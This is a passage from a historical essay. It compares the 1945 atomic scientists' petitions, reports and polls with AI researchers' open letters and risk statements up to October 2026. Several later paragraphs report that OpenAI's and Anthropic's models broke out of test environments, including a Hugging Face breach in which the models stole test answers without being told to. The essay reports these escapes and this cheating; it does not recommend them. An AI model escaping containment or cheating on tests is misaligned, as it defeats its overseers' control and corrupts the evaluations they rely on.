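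The Panel replied to the Interim Committee on 16 June in *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. They reported that their colleagues disagreed about the bomb's first use, but they sided with those who wanted to use it at once and wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

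Franck's committee had proposed a demonstration chiefly to build trust for later negotiations, and had doubted that the first bombs would end the war. The Panel judged a demonstration mainly by whether it would make Japan surrender. It reported the view that immediate use would improve postwar international relations, but did not explain why. The letter also omits the practical problems with a demonstration, such as the chance that the bomb would fail and the small number available. The Panel ended by denying any special competence in political, social or military problems, although it had just given advice on one.

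On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its decision to recommend using the bomb without warning on a military installation or war plant close to homes, as worded in Teaching American History's *recommendations on the immediate use of nuclear weapons*. The committee took up only part of the Panel's advice about other countries. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, it concluded that Truman should mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

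One member, Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, came to disagree. He wrote a memorandum against using the bomb without warning and left his post on 1 July. According to Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Bard then told Truman in person that the naval blockade of Japan made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the invasion carefully. Bard was a senior official with access to the President, but he did not change the plan.

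### Which premises later events bore out

The forecast about secrecy was nearly exact. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had helped, and the bomb was largely a copy of the one used on Nagasaki, so the date doesn't show how long Soviet physicists would have needed on their own. But Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, tested a bomb in 1952, and France followed in 1960. The Soviet Union also found the uranium it needed, at home and in Eastern Europe.

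The Franck Report's estimate that other countries would need eight to ten years to draw level with the United States was about right for the type of weapon. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. The estimate was wrong for the number of weapons, because the American arsenal was still roughly ten times as large. An arms race followed, and by 2020 nine states had nearly 14,000 weapons in total, according to *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020).

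Franck and his colleagues were less accurate on two other points. They thought the threat of retaliation would give little protection, partly because aircraft would have to carry the bombs. Missiles hidden in submarines later made retaliation very hard to prevent, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though luck may have played a part. Franck's group also doubted that the American public would support a surprise atomic attack, but 85% approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll in August 1945.

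The Franck Report expressed doubt that the first bombs would end the war. It is hard to judge whether that doubt was justified, because Japan offered to surrender on 10 August, one day after the second bomb and two days after the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. Historians still dispute how much each event mattered.

The argument depended most on the premise about trust, which nobody can test. Negotiations on international control failed in 1946, as the committee had feared. But Stalin knew about the bomb from his spies and had reasons for distrust before Hiroshima, so the talks might have failed after a demonstration too. The committee itself said that a demonstration without an agreement would also start the arms race. The surprise attack probably made an agreement somewhat harder to reach, but the evidence does not show that it prevented one.

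### Szilard's two versions

Szilard, who had worked on the Franck Report, now changed his approach. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He wrote that arguments of expediency could support either side and would need a full analysis of the postwar situation, which would not fit in a short petition. He thought the chance of changing events might be small, but he wanted many scientists to go on record.

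He supported this with a comparison to Germany. Many of his colleagues blamed individual Germans for not protesting their country's crimes, even though protest would have put their lives at risk. The scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He argued that they also had a special responsibility because the public did not know there was a choice to make. Szilard thus treated the scientists' secret knowledge as the source of a duty to speak, whereas the Franck Report presents it mainly as a reason to listen to their forecasts.

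The first version of the petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 3 July. Szilard called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and wrote that American bombers were already using methods that Americans had condemned when Germany bombed England. He asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, but allowed that the United States might have to reconsider if it announced its surrender terms and Japan still refused. The museum overstates his position when it describes the petition as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed. Szilard then rewrote the text to win more support and never submitted this version.

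The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard removed the passage about annihilating cities and the criticism of American bombing. He now conceded that if Japan knew the surrender terms and refused them, the United States might in certain circumstances be forced to use the bomb. The signers asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before making that decision. Szilard also added a warning that rival powers with uncontrolled atomic weapons would put every city in constant danger, and he argued that America's lead obliged it to show restraint. These additions partly restored the practical argument he had left out of the 3 July version.

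Writers disagree about how many people signed the Szilard petition. The copy in the National Archives has 70 names, including Szilard's. Some accounts give 69 because they count only his co-signers. Szilard wrote in August 1945 that 67 scientists had signed, and Gest also counted 67 when he examined the files, but the complete list of names in the archive copy is better evidence than either count. The signers ranged from Eugene Wigner, a leading theorist, to junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Only two of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report signed the petition, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson.

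### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where many people were willing to sign. Military authorities soon stopped it from circulating, on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb was nearly ready. Several other texts came out of the same debate, and secondary accounts often confuse them.

| Text | Signatures | What the signers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| First Szilard petition, 3 July | 59 | No use in the present phase of the war |
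| Variant of 13 July | 18 | Use only after an offer of acceptable terms and convincing warnings, with the allies sharing responsibility |
| Final Szilard petition, 17 July | 70 | No use unless Japan has refused detailed public terms |
| Clinton Laboratories statement, Oak Ridge | 67 | A description and demonstration of the bomb, then a chance to surrender, before unrestricted use |

The 67 Oak Ridge signatures that the museum and others attribute to Szilard's petition, including Gest's, appear under the Clinton Laboratories statement. That statement asks for a demonstration and does not mention published terms. With the corrected Chicago figure, the last three texts in the table have about 155 signatures in total.

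Some scientists at the Clinton Laboratories wrote a counter-petition in favor of using the bomb at once if it would save "even a handful of American lives". They asked whether soldiers were not part of the nation whose life the bomb was supposed to protect. They saw no point in moral arguments about a weapon when war itself was immoral, and believed that most Americans, especially those with children fighting in the Pacific, would agree. They also complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security.

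The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard had sent it to Edward Teller, who consulted Oppenheimer. Teller later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply political pressure. The journalist Peter Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest concludes that he only dissuaded Teller. Teller may not have needed much persuading, since he wrote to Szilard in July 1945 that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Oppenheimer's advice is hard to reconcile with his own conduct, since he had signed the Panel's recommendation for military use a few weeks earlier. He seems to have objected to scientists organising outside official channels, which he could use as a member of the Panel.

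### The Daniels poll

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945), *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reports that section chiefs showed the questions to people individually and that each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which Daniels did not poll.

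The transcribed report dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the vote before the test of 16 July. Thursday 12 July fits both the weekday in the report and Ptak's order of events.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
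| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly in an experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

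The meaning of the result depends on what the 69 people who chose option 2 had in mind. They might have wanted an explosion over an empty part of Japan, or an attack on a naval base or a war plant that would kill many people. The promise of a new chance to surrender "before full use" suggests something limited. But options 3 and 4 describe an "experimental" demonstration, so the word "military" in option 2 suggests an attack. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, uses "military demonstration" in that sense, to describe the direct military use that the Scientific Panel favoured. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's list of the options considered in 1945 separates a demonstration before observers from one against a military target.

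Options 2, 3 and 4 together received 124 of 150 votes, or 83%. People sometimes cite this as a majority of over 80% for a harmless demonstration, but only options 3 and 4 are clearly harmless, and they received 55 votes, or 37%. Support for a harmless demonstration would reach 80%, or 120 votes, only if at least 65 of the 69 people who chose option 2 meant a harmless explosion. A simple majority would require only 21 of them, so it is quite possible that most voters wanted one, though the poll results can't confirm it.

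The opposite reading has the same weakness. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's Manhattan District under General Groves, later added options 1 and 2 and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. The figures do show that 85% chose something other than option 1, but they are poor evidence of how many supported Szilard's petition, because none of the options mentioned publishing surrender terms.

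### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard reluctantly agreed to send the petition through official channels. Gest reports that Szilard handed it to Compton on 19 July in a sealed envelope, asking that only someone authorised to open the President's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols on 24 July, and Nichols sent it to Groves the next day, together with the other petitions and the poll.

Nichols recommended forwarding everything to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would encourage scientists to keep their political ideas within official channels, and he claimed that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans. Groves held them for a week before his office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's staff filed them away. Gest's own chronology has Stimson back from Europe by 30 July, with only Truman still abroad,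 although some accounts say the papers were filed because Stimson was still in Europe.

Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, gave the official reasons in a memorandum of May 1946: the proper authorities had already settled the question, and scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The second reason is weak. The Panel had told the Interim Committee that scientists disagreed, but that was a month before the petition existed, and all four Panel members had recommended military use. Scientists who disagreed with the Panel still had to go through it to use the official channel.

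Even prompt delivery of the petition would probably have changed little. The Army issued the order to bomb Japan on 25 July, the day Nichols wrote to Groves. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, never seriously expected the petition to do more than perhaps influence the choice of targets.

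Szilard's concessions had also made the final version easier to satisfy. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which publicly demanded Japan's surrender and promised that Japanese soldiers could return home to peaceful lives. Japan's government rejected it. Truman could have argued that he had met the petition's first condition. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed, since they left the Emperor's future open, and that Japan did not know what weapon it faced. But only the other texts had requested a warning about the bomb.

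After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition in the journal *Science*. The Manhattan District first raised no objection, then insisted that the text was secret and warned him that publishing it would break his employment contract. An officer suggested that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Szilard wrote to Robert Hutchins, the University of Chicago's chancellor, that scientists should be willing to hold back in public while the government sought international control, but that such restraint had to be voluntary. He still withdrew the petition from *Science*, and the government kept it classified until 1958.

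## AI researchers' risk statements and open letters

Unlike Szilard, AI researchers can post an appeal online and collect a thousand signatures in a day. Some of their texts are risk statements, in which the signers say a danger is serious without necessarily proposing a policy. Others are open letters, in which the signers ask a government or company to act. Many people have signed several of these texts, although the requests differ greatly.

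| Request | Text | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of a danger | *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Hundreds |
| A stop | Letter on a six-month pause, March 2023 | Over 1,000 at first, later over 30,000 |
| A stop | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 850 at launch, soon over 1,500 |
| Protection for speaking | "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 |
| Limits on use | "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Over 200 at first, later nearly 1,000 |
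| The ability to slow down later | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August |
| Containment rules and a body to oversee them | Scientists' letter, October 2026 | About 420 |

Most of these texts contain little new evidence of danger, but they can create common knowledge, meaning that readers learn what the signers think and that everyone else now knows it too. The Center for AI Safety gave this as one purpose of its 2023 statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave it as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* three years later. Common knowledge can also help officials, according to a reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers and commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). The reader wrote that policymakers know they cannot judge the technology themselves,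 so credible public statements give them cover to act.

### The appeals of 2023 and 2024

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported more than 1,000 early signers, including Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and engineers from Google and DeepMind. Bengio also signed. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The institute then began checking new signatures. No major lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

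The letter cited a well-known paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who objected. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they replied that AI was already doing harm, and that the harm came from the people and companies deploying it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought its "fearmongering and AI hype" drew attention to imaginary digital minds.

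Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did several Chinese scientists and a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It committed them to nothing, which probably explains why people competing to build the technology were willing to sign. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The Center's statement may have helped make that view respectable, but nobody can separate its effect from that of ChatGPT's sudden fame.

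In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous ways to report risks, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all those still at OpenAI.

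Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. In the accompanying interviews, its organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, made only one specific complaint, about how Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4. But the group said that contracts prevented its members from giving details, which would explain why they gave so few. OpenAI had already promised to remove some of the harshest terms after a news report about them, and it set up an anonymous hotline. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects frontier-lab employees who report catastrophic risks, which gave the smallest of these groups part of what it wanted.

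### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The pause letter had set a minimum of six months, whereas the 2025 call has no end date and leaves the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, which is a serious gap because the field's founders disagree in public.

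Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported more than 850 signers at launch, and BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* soon reported over 1,500. Most of the signers were not insiders. Hinton, Bengio and Russell joined an unusual political mix, which Particle News reports included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a Vatican adviser; and Prince Harry.

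According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that month, although all the major ones had signed the extinction statement. They were willing to call the danger serious but not to accept a restriction on their work.

The statement concerned only AI that surpasses people, but journalists almost immediately reported a broader request. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most subjects.

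### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Department of War's terms, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to do the same. They objected to two uses, domestic mass surveillance and killing people without human oversight. They argued that the department was telling each company that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

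Suppose a company gains b if both companies refuse, loses l if it refuses and its rival gives in, and gets nothing if it gives in, whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival will refuse with probability p, refusing is worthwhile when pb > (1 − p)l, which means p > l/(b + l). If the loss would be three times the gain, each company has to be more than 75% sure that the other will refuse. A public letter might raise p, but it shows what staff think, and p depends on what executives will do.

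Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The organisers, who did not work for an AI company, verified that every signer was a current employee, and about half of the signers kept their names private. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The Decoder reported that over 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits.

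Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, but the contract it eventually signed permits use in autonomous kill chains. Even a precise request from staff, like the one in the letter, can achieve little once their employer decides otherwise.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI labs published a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to slow progress down, they argued, but competition keeps any one company or country from doing so alone, and the world lacks the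 means to slow everyone together.

The signers asked for an option to slow down, not for a pause. Many headlines got this wrong. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) made the same mistake. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) correctly wrote, "It is not a call to stop." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

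Building a way to slow AI development is different from using it, and no such way exists yet. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) explains that companies and countries would slow down together only if each could verify that the others were doing so. Some of the necessary research has started. Mowshowitz points to work from MIRI showing that a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if its operator reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a lab's calculations to check whether the lab had used its chips as it claimed.

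Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 on 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes a tally from the first evening by Andrew Trask, who found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division (1.9%). The percentages are rough because Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn. The figures are also a poor measure of opinion, since the letter had been public for only hours and many people may not have seen it or may avoid petitions.

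Much of its force came from its senior signatories, who included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously absent.

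The wording was loose enough to accommodate signers who wanted quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared automated AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Someone else at OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop.

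Nate Soares, president of MIRI, called the statement's wording soft-pedalling. Its opening describes a much better future as "not guaranteed", which Soares considered a strange way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of disaster is 2–20% or above 90%. He preferred to write that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's sentence, but thought many signatories would have refused to sign if it had included the word "stop". Both seem right, because the vague language persuaded executives to sign but also lets them interpret it as they like.

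Other groups appealed to the same government that month. On 24 July Microsoft and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 235 companies eventually signed. They argued that keeping advanced AI in a few closed models creates its own danger, because many people depend on those models and few outsiders can inspect them. OpenAI backed both this text and *Pacing the Frontier*, while Anthropic backed only the latter. More than 200 participants in a Nobel laureates' assembly called for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions and for work to make a coordinated slowdown possible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that treating extreme concentration of power as the only safe path "seems dangerous", although his chief AI scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

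### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) that on 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries issued an open letter in response to the break-ins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out during tests. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto, said in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the group drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

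CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) reports 420 signers and describes the text more fully. The scientists said the failures showed irresponsible neglect of standard security practice and that better isolated test environments could have prevented them. They wanted organisations working with models capable of hacking to isolate those models completely and immediately. An international body would then standardise good practice and keep a register of every containment failure. It would later publish the register so that researchers could learn from the failures and hold developers to account.

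Scientists had already proposed an international body to prevent the development of dangerous models, in a letter covered by Fortune (2024). In September 2025, 200 experts and former heads of government asked for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, such as copying itself without human help, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The October letter was narrower and was based on actual incidents, so even someone who thinks extinction from AI is impossible could sign it.

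### Compared with the documents of 1945

The atomic scientists wrote for far fewer readers than AI researchers do, but they could tell those readers more. Franck's committee filled its secret report with technical forecasts because its intended readers were cleared to see them. AI researchers can say publicly that they are afraid, but their contracts often prevent them from describing what they have seen. Mowshowitz cites the policy researcher Tim Fist, who observed that *Pacing the Frontier* offers lawmakers no conclusive evidence of the danger. The public learned more from the two companies' accounts of the Hugging Face breach. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports, based on those accounts, that OpenAI's models took 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

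Franck wrote to the Secretary of War and Szilard to the President, and both had to rely on intermediaries who disagreed with them. Groves's office could lock Szilard's petition in a safe, but no one can do that with a letter on a public website. However, a public letter to "the US government" has no particular recipient who must reply. "We Will Not Be Divided" is the closest AI equivalent to an appeal up a chain of command, since its signers wrote to the people they worked for.

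The two cases differ most clearly in the seniority of the signers. Szilard's signers were mostly working scientists, and the project's leaders, including Compton, Oppenheimer and Groves, opposed them. In 2026 a chief executive and several chief scientists signed alongside their staff. Executives had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, but in 2026 they accepted that governments might one day have to slow their own companies. Their support removes the opposition from leaders that stopped Szilard, but it also makes the text less of a protest, because some of the signers run the work they are worried about.

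Most employees risked very little by signing *Pacing the Frontier* once their employers had endorsed it. The Army, by contrast, stopped the petition at Oak Ridge and later warned Szilard that publishing it would break his contract. The "Right to Warn" group's situation was closer to his. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, expecting to lose his shares as a result. Half of the staff who signed the military letter hid their names, which suggests they feared for their careers.

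The AI texts vary in precision as much as the 1945 ones did. The Oak Ridge statement asked for a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender before unrestricted use of the bomb, and an official could easily tell whether the government had done that. The same is true of the requests in the pause letter, the military letter and the October letter. Compliance with *Pacing the Frontier* would be hard to judge, because a small research grant and a treaty would both count as supporting an international effort. Its drafters gave up precision to gain signatures, much as Szilard cut the harshest passages from his petition and raised its signatures from 59 to 70.

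### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. When Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, many people dismissed his post as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios replied in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that influential researchers had held the same view for years. Hinton, who left Google to speak freely and had no product to advertise, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

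A warning is evidence of real fear only if people who are not afraid would be less likely to give it. Suppose 90% of worried executives would sign a statement, and 60% of unworried ones would sign it for the publicity. A reader who thought an executive was 50% likely to be worried should raise that estimate to only 60% after seeing the signature. If 30% of worried researchers would resign and speak out, but only 3% of unworried ones would, a reader who started at 50% should move to 91% after a researcher did so. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why warnings that require a personal sacrifice deserve more trust than those that don't, although even a sincere warning can be wrong.

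Using fear to sell AI is also risky, because it invites regulation and the companies already face strong public opposition to their data centres. The related charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, called it outrageous for the two leading American labs to seek worldwide limits on the whole sector. Limits on frontier AI would restrict the leading labs first, but could also preserve their advantage by stopping others from catching up. A good agreement would have to address that risk, whatever the signers' motives.

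Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond everyone else's comprehension, and that journalists therefore assume the builders must know best. Building a model teaches someone how it behaves in tests, but much less about how governments, markets and the public will respond, and forecasts of extinction depend on those responses too. Franck's committee, for example, predicted Soviet physics well but misjudged American public opinion.

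The size of a warning's audience is a poor guide to its truth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's posts, which had over 100 million views, with Jan Leike's very similar resignation message of 2024, which had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, reached about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the audience. He also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

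### Signers who keep building

Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mocked the letter *Pacing the Frontier* as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing," implying that signers who believed what they wrote could simply stop. Signers usually reply that if one lab halted, a less careful rival would take the lead. Viemccoy defended the letter as a request for something the labs cannot do on their own. Geoff Penington, another signer at OpenAI, added that competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

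This is a reason not to demand that one company stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the executives offered so little themselves. The AI Daily Brief observed that co-founders and chief scientists had the standing to propose a date, a coalition or a first draft of criteria. Each company could also have promised to slow down if named rivals did the same, which would have required nothing of it unless the others agreed. When he signed, Schulman said he wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

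China is the other difficulty. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. It probably would not, which is why the signers asked for an international effort. Ball argued that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. But the statement never mentions China, and the AI Daily Brief thought that doing so would have made it far stronger.

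### Researchers who reject the danger

The signers do not speak for the whole field. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Individual estimates are hard to compare because they often concern different events. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters much milder than extinction.

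LeCun is the best-known dissenter. In 2024 he called the idea that AI would threaten humanity "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. He argued that language models were less intelligent than a house cat because they lacked its understanding of the physical world and ability to plan. In May 2026 he also attacked executives who predict mass job losses (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*).

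Later developments have undermined LeCun's argument about ability. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models could plan and carry out a break-in over several days, and one of them had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing mathematical problems. He may still be right that scaling up language models will not produce a good understanding of the physical world, but a system can do great damage through computers without that understanding.

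Bender's objection applies however capable the models are. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that she saw the harm in the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts many claims about AI's abilities, had still signed the pause letter, and he replied that he would not let the perfect be the enemy of the good. A person can worry about both these harms and extinction, and some remedies, such as outside audits, would help with both. But the two compete for politicians' attention, and in September 2026 extinction was getting most of it.

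LeCun did not sign the October letter either. He has argued that the recent escapes were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. The signers also blamed poor engineering, so his view supports much of what they asked for. The Center for AI Safety considers the Hugging Face attack more than an engineering failure, because nobody had told the models to break out and steal the test answers. Better isolation would have stopped the theft but would not have removed the models' tendency to cheat. That tendency matters less if engineers can keep building enclosures that the next models cannot escape.

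## How the atomic scientists lost influence, and where they kept it

Marginalization is the loss of a group's ability to change the decisions it cares about. Officials may still consult the group, and its public letters may still reach millions of readers. A group can also lose an argument without being marginalized. Suppose a government builds a proposed weapon 80% of the time when its scientific advisers recommend it and 50% of the time when they oppose it. The advisers lose half of their arguments against weapons, but their advice changes the probability of building one by 30 percentage points. If the government builds the weapon 80% of the time whatever they say, they have no influence, although they will look influential whenever they happen to agree with the government's decision.

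Because historians cannot rerun a decision with different advice, they have to judge the scientists' influence by looking for a pattern across several decisions and for signs that officials would have acted differently without them. The atomic scientists failed to change the plan to bomb Japan in 1945, but they beat the War Department in Congress within a few months, so the first defeat had not marginalized them.

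### The May-Johnson bill and the Atomic Energy Act

For two months after Hiroshima the project's scientists stayed quiet in public. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004) attributes this to a War Department request for restraint. On 3 October 1945 the department's atomic energy bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, reached Congress. It proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, both of whom could be military officers. The commission would control ores, plants and patents, and would have power over fission research of any scale. Breaking its security rules could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and passing on information with intent to harm American interests could bring thirty years and $300,000.

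The bill allowed military officers in the top posts but didn't require them, so Drueding doesn't think it was an open attempt to gain military control. The scientists objected at least as much to what it left out, since it made no allowance for a future international agreement and ignored peaceful uses of atomic energy. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

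Their own leaders disagreed with them, and on 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Herbert Anderson, who had held back his thesis for Szilard in 1940, wrote that his confidence in these men was shaken and that they must have been duped. Drueding traces the split to the war, when scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict compartmentalization and distrusted the Army, while those at Los Alamos had been free to talk to one another and were readier to believe Oppenheimer's promise to improve the bill.

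The House committee had closed its hearings after one day of testimony from the Secretary of War, Groves and two senior science administrators. It reopened them for a second day largely because the scientists protested, and Szilard and Anderson spoke. By the end of October, representatives of the main laboratories had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them, and by the end of the year the bill had stalled.

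Senator Brien McMahon then introduced an alternative, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. It put atomic energy under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five full-time civilian commissioners. This is the clearest case of scientists changing a major decision, because the War Department and three of the four members of the Scientific Panel had supported the bill that failed. But conditions were unusually good. Few members of Congress had a settled opinion, hardly anyone else could explain the subject, and a single legislature could give the scientists what they wanted.

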